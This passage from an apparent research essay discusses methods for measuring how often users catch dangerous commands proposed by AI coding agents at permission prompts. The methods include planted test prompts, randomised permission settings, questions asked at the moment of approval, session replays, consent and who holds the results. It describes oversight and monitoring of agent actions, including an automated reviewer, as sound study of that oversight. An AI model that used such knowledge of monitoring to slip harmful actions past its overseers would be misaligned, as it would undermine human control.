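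Without planted prompts, researchers would have to wait for dangerous ones to occur naturally. If one natural prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, someone would have to label about 185,000 prompts to find 185 dangerous ones. At a minute each, that would take about 3,100 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work.

Even a very accurate labeller could distort the result. Suppose she recognises every dangerous prompt but labels one in 1,000 harmless prompts as dangerous. About half of the 370 prompts she labels as dangerous would be harmless. If users refuse 14% of the truly dangerous prompts and 3% of the harmless ones, their catch rate would appear to be 8.5% instead of 14%.

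A model could select suspicious prompts for people to label, which would save most of the work. But it might miss the same well-disguised dangers that users miss, and the estimated catch rate would then be too high. Labelling a random sample of the prompts the model did not select would help show how many dangerous ones it missed.

A sample large enough to describe a group can still be far too small to judge any one person. Buser and colleagues found that reaching a reliability of 0.7, which they consider enough only for a first indication, took roughly 100 planted images per screener. By the last half-year, when most screeners scored highly and differed less, the same reliability took 189. One or two planted prompts would therefore be too few to rank developers.

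### Random settings, short questions and replayed sessions

**Randomly assigning permission settings** would let researchers compare manual approval with an automated reviewer in groups that are similar on average. The groups may differ if users choose their own settings. Some users would switch back, so researchers should compare everyone by the setting they were assigned, not the one they used. Assigning people to bypass mode on their own computers would be hard to justify, so the study should include only settings that are reasonably safe for their work.

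Random assignment doesn't show which actions were bad, so researchers can't calculate a catch rate unless they also plant errors. It can show whether one setting leads to fewer accidents, but accidents are rare. Detecting a fall from one serious accident in 1,000 sessions to one in 2,000 would take about 47,000 sessions in each group, which the company selling an agent could collect but a university probably couldn't.

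**Short questions at the moment of approval** could show what a user had understood, which a log of decisions cannot. Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) used a similar method in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, asking more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users on the spot why they had heeded or ignored a real warning.

People may not admit that they didn't read a prompt, so it would be more useful to ask them something with a right answer, such as which folder a command will delete. The product has to ask after the user decides, or the question will remind her to look. If the shop developer were asked before her decision whether `reports_old` contained files outside git, she might check and save the spreadsheet, and the study would not measure whether she would have checked without the question. Asking about only a small random share of prompts would limit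 the effect on how users treat later ones, but people who answer such questions may still be more conscientious than those who dismiss them.

**Showing users replays of their own past sessions** would help identify unwanted actions that an outsider can't recognise. Researchers could show the developer each command, what it changed and what she answered at the time, then ask whether she would still want it. If the replay listed the contents of the deleted folder, she might recognise the spreadsheet. The researchers could then compare her new judgement with the original log.

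Hindsight, however, makes errors look more obvious than they were, and users may defend decisions they have already made. Evans and colleagues describe a similar problem in studies of past mammograms, where estimates of the share of cancers that radiologists missed range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the reviewer knows that a later mammogram showed cancer. In a study of agents, researchers could hide the outcome from some users and compare their judgments of the commands with those of users who saw it. Replays also show only the sessions that users agree to share, and developers may be least willing to share those that went badly.

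### Consent, trust and who holds the results

Hidden tests work only if people don't know which cases are tests, but researchers can still ask for consent. The radiologists agreed to take part in a study without knowing which mammograms were planted. Lain and colleagues had their university's ethics board waive consent in advance. Employees knew that the company sent simulated phishing emails, but they learned of the study only afterwards. They then had 60 days to withdraw, and 14 did. Employees at UC San Diego Health also knew about the simulations, but the only debriefing was the training page that some saw after clicking.

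People don't expect their agents to show them fake prompts, so asking for consent beforehand, as Evans and colleagues did, seems fairest. The consent form could state that the product will occasionally test how people work with it over the next six months, and that no test will run a command or damage a file. It doesn't need to mention permission prompts. People who agree may be more careful than those who decline, and signing the form may make them more alert. Comparing how often they refused ordinary prompts before and after signing would show part of any increase in alertness.

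A fake prompt could also damage trust in the product. A user who thinks her agent tried to delete her home directory might spend an hour investigating or warn her colleagues. In the mammogram study, radiologists learned that a case was planted only if they tried to file a final abnormal report. A product could similarly reveal the test as soon as a user refuses the command, and wait until the study ends to tell users who approved it.

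People who know about the tests may mistake a real danger for a test. A user who has learned that actions shown in tests are never carried out might approve a real deletion because it looks like a test. Buser and colleagues describe a related risk at airports, where screeners may assume that a bag is safe once the system confirms that it contains no planted image. Lain and colleagues interviewed some employees who made the opposite mistake and thought a test was a real attack. Participants in a study of agents would need a clear instruction to treat every prompt as real.

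Employees also need protection from the results. European rules require airport screeners who score too low on planted images to retrain, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. In the Swiss study, the warning emails also went to employees' managers. UC San Diego Health promised that performance would not affect employment. That promise would be especially important in an agent study with one planted prompt per person. If the true catch rate were 14%, 86% of developers would fail, and each person's single result would be very weak evidence of how they usually worked.

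Whoever holds the results decides what others learn from them. The Swiss company gave the researchers records with random identifiers instead of names. In an agent study, the product's vendor would probably have to insert the prompts, but it has an interest in which commands people miss. So an independent group could choose the commands, publish its analysis plan in advance and hold the individual results. The employer and the vendor would receive only totals, and the group would be free to publish those totals even if they made the product look bad.
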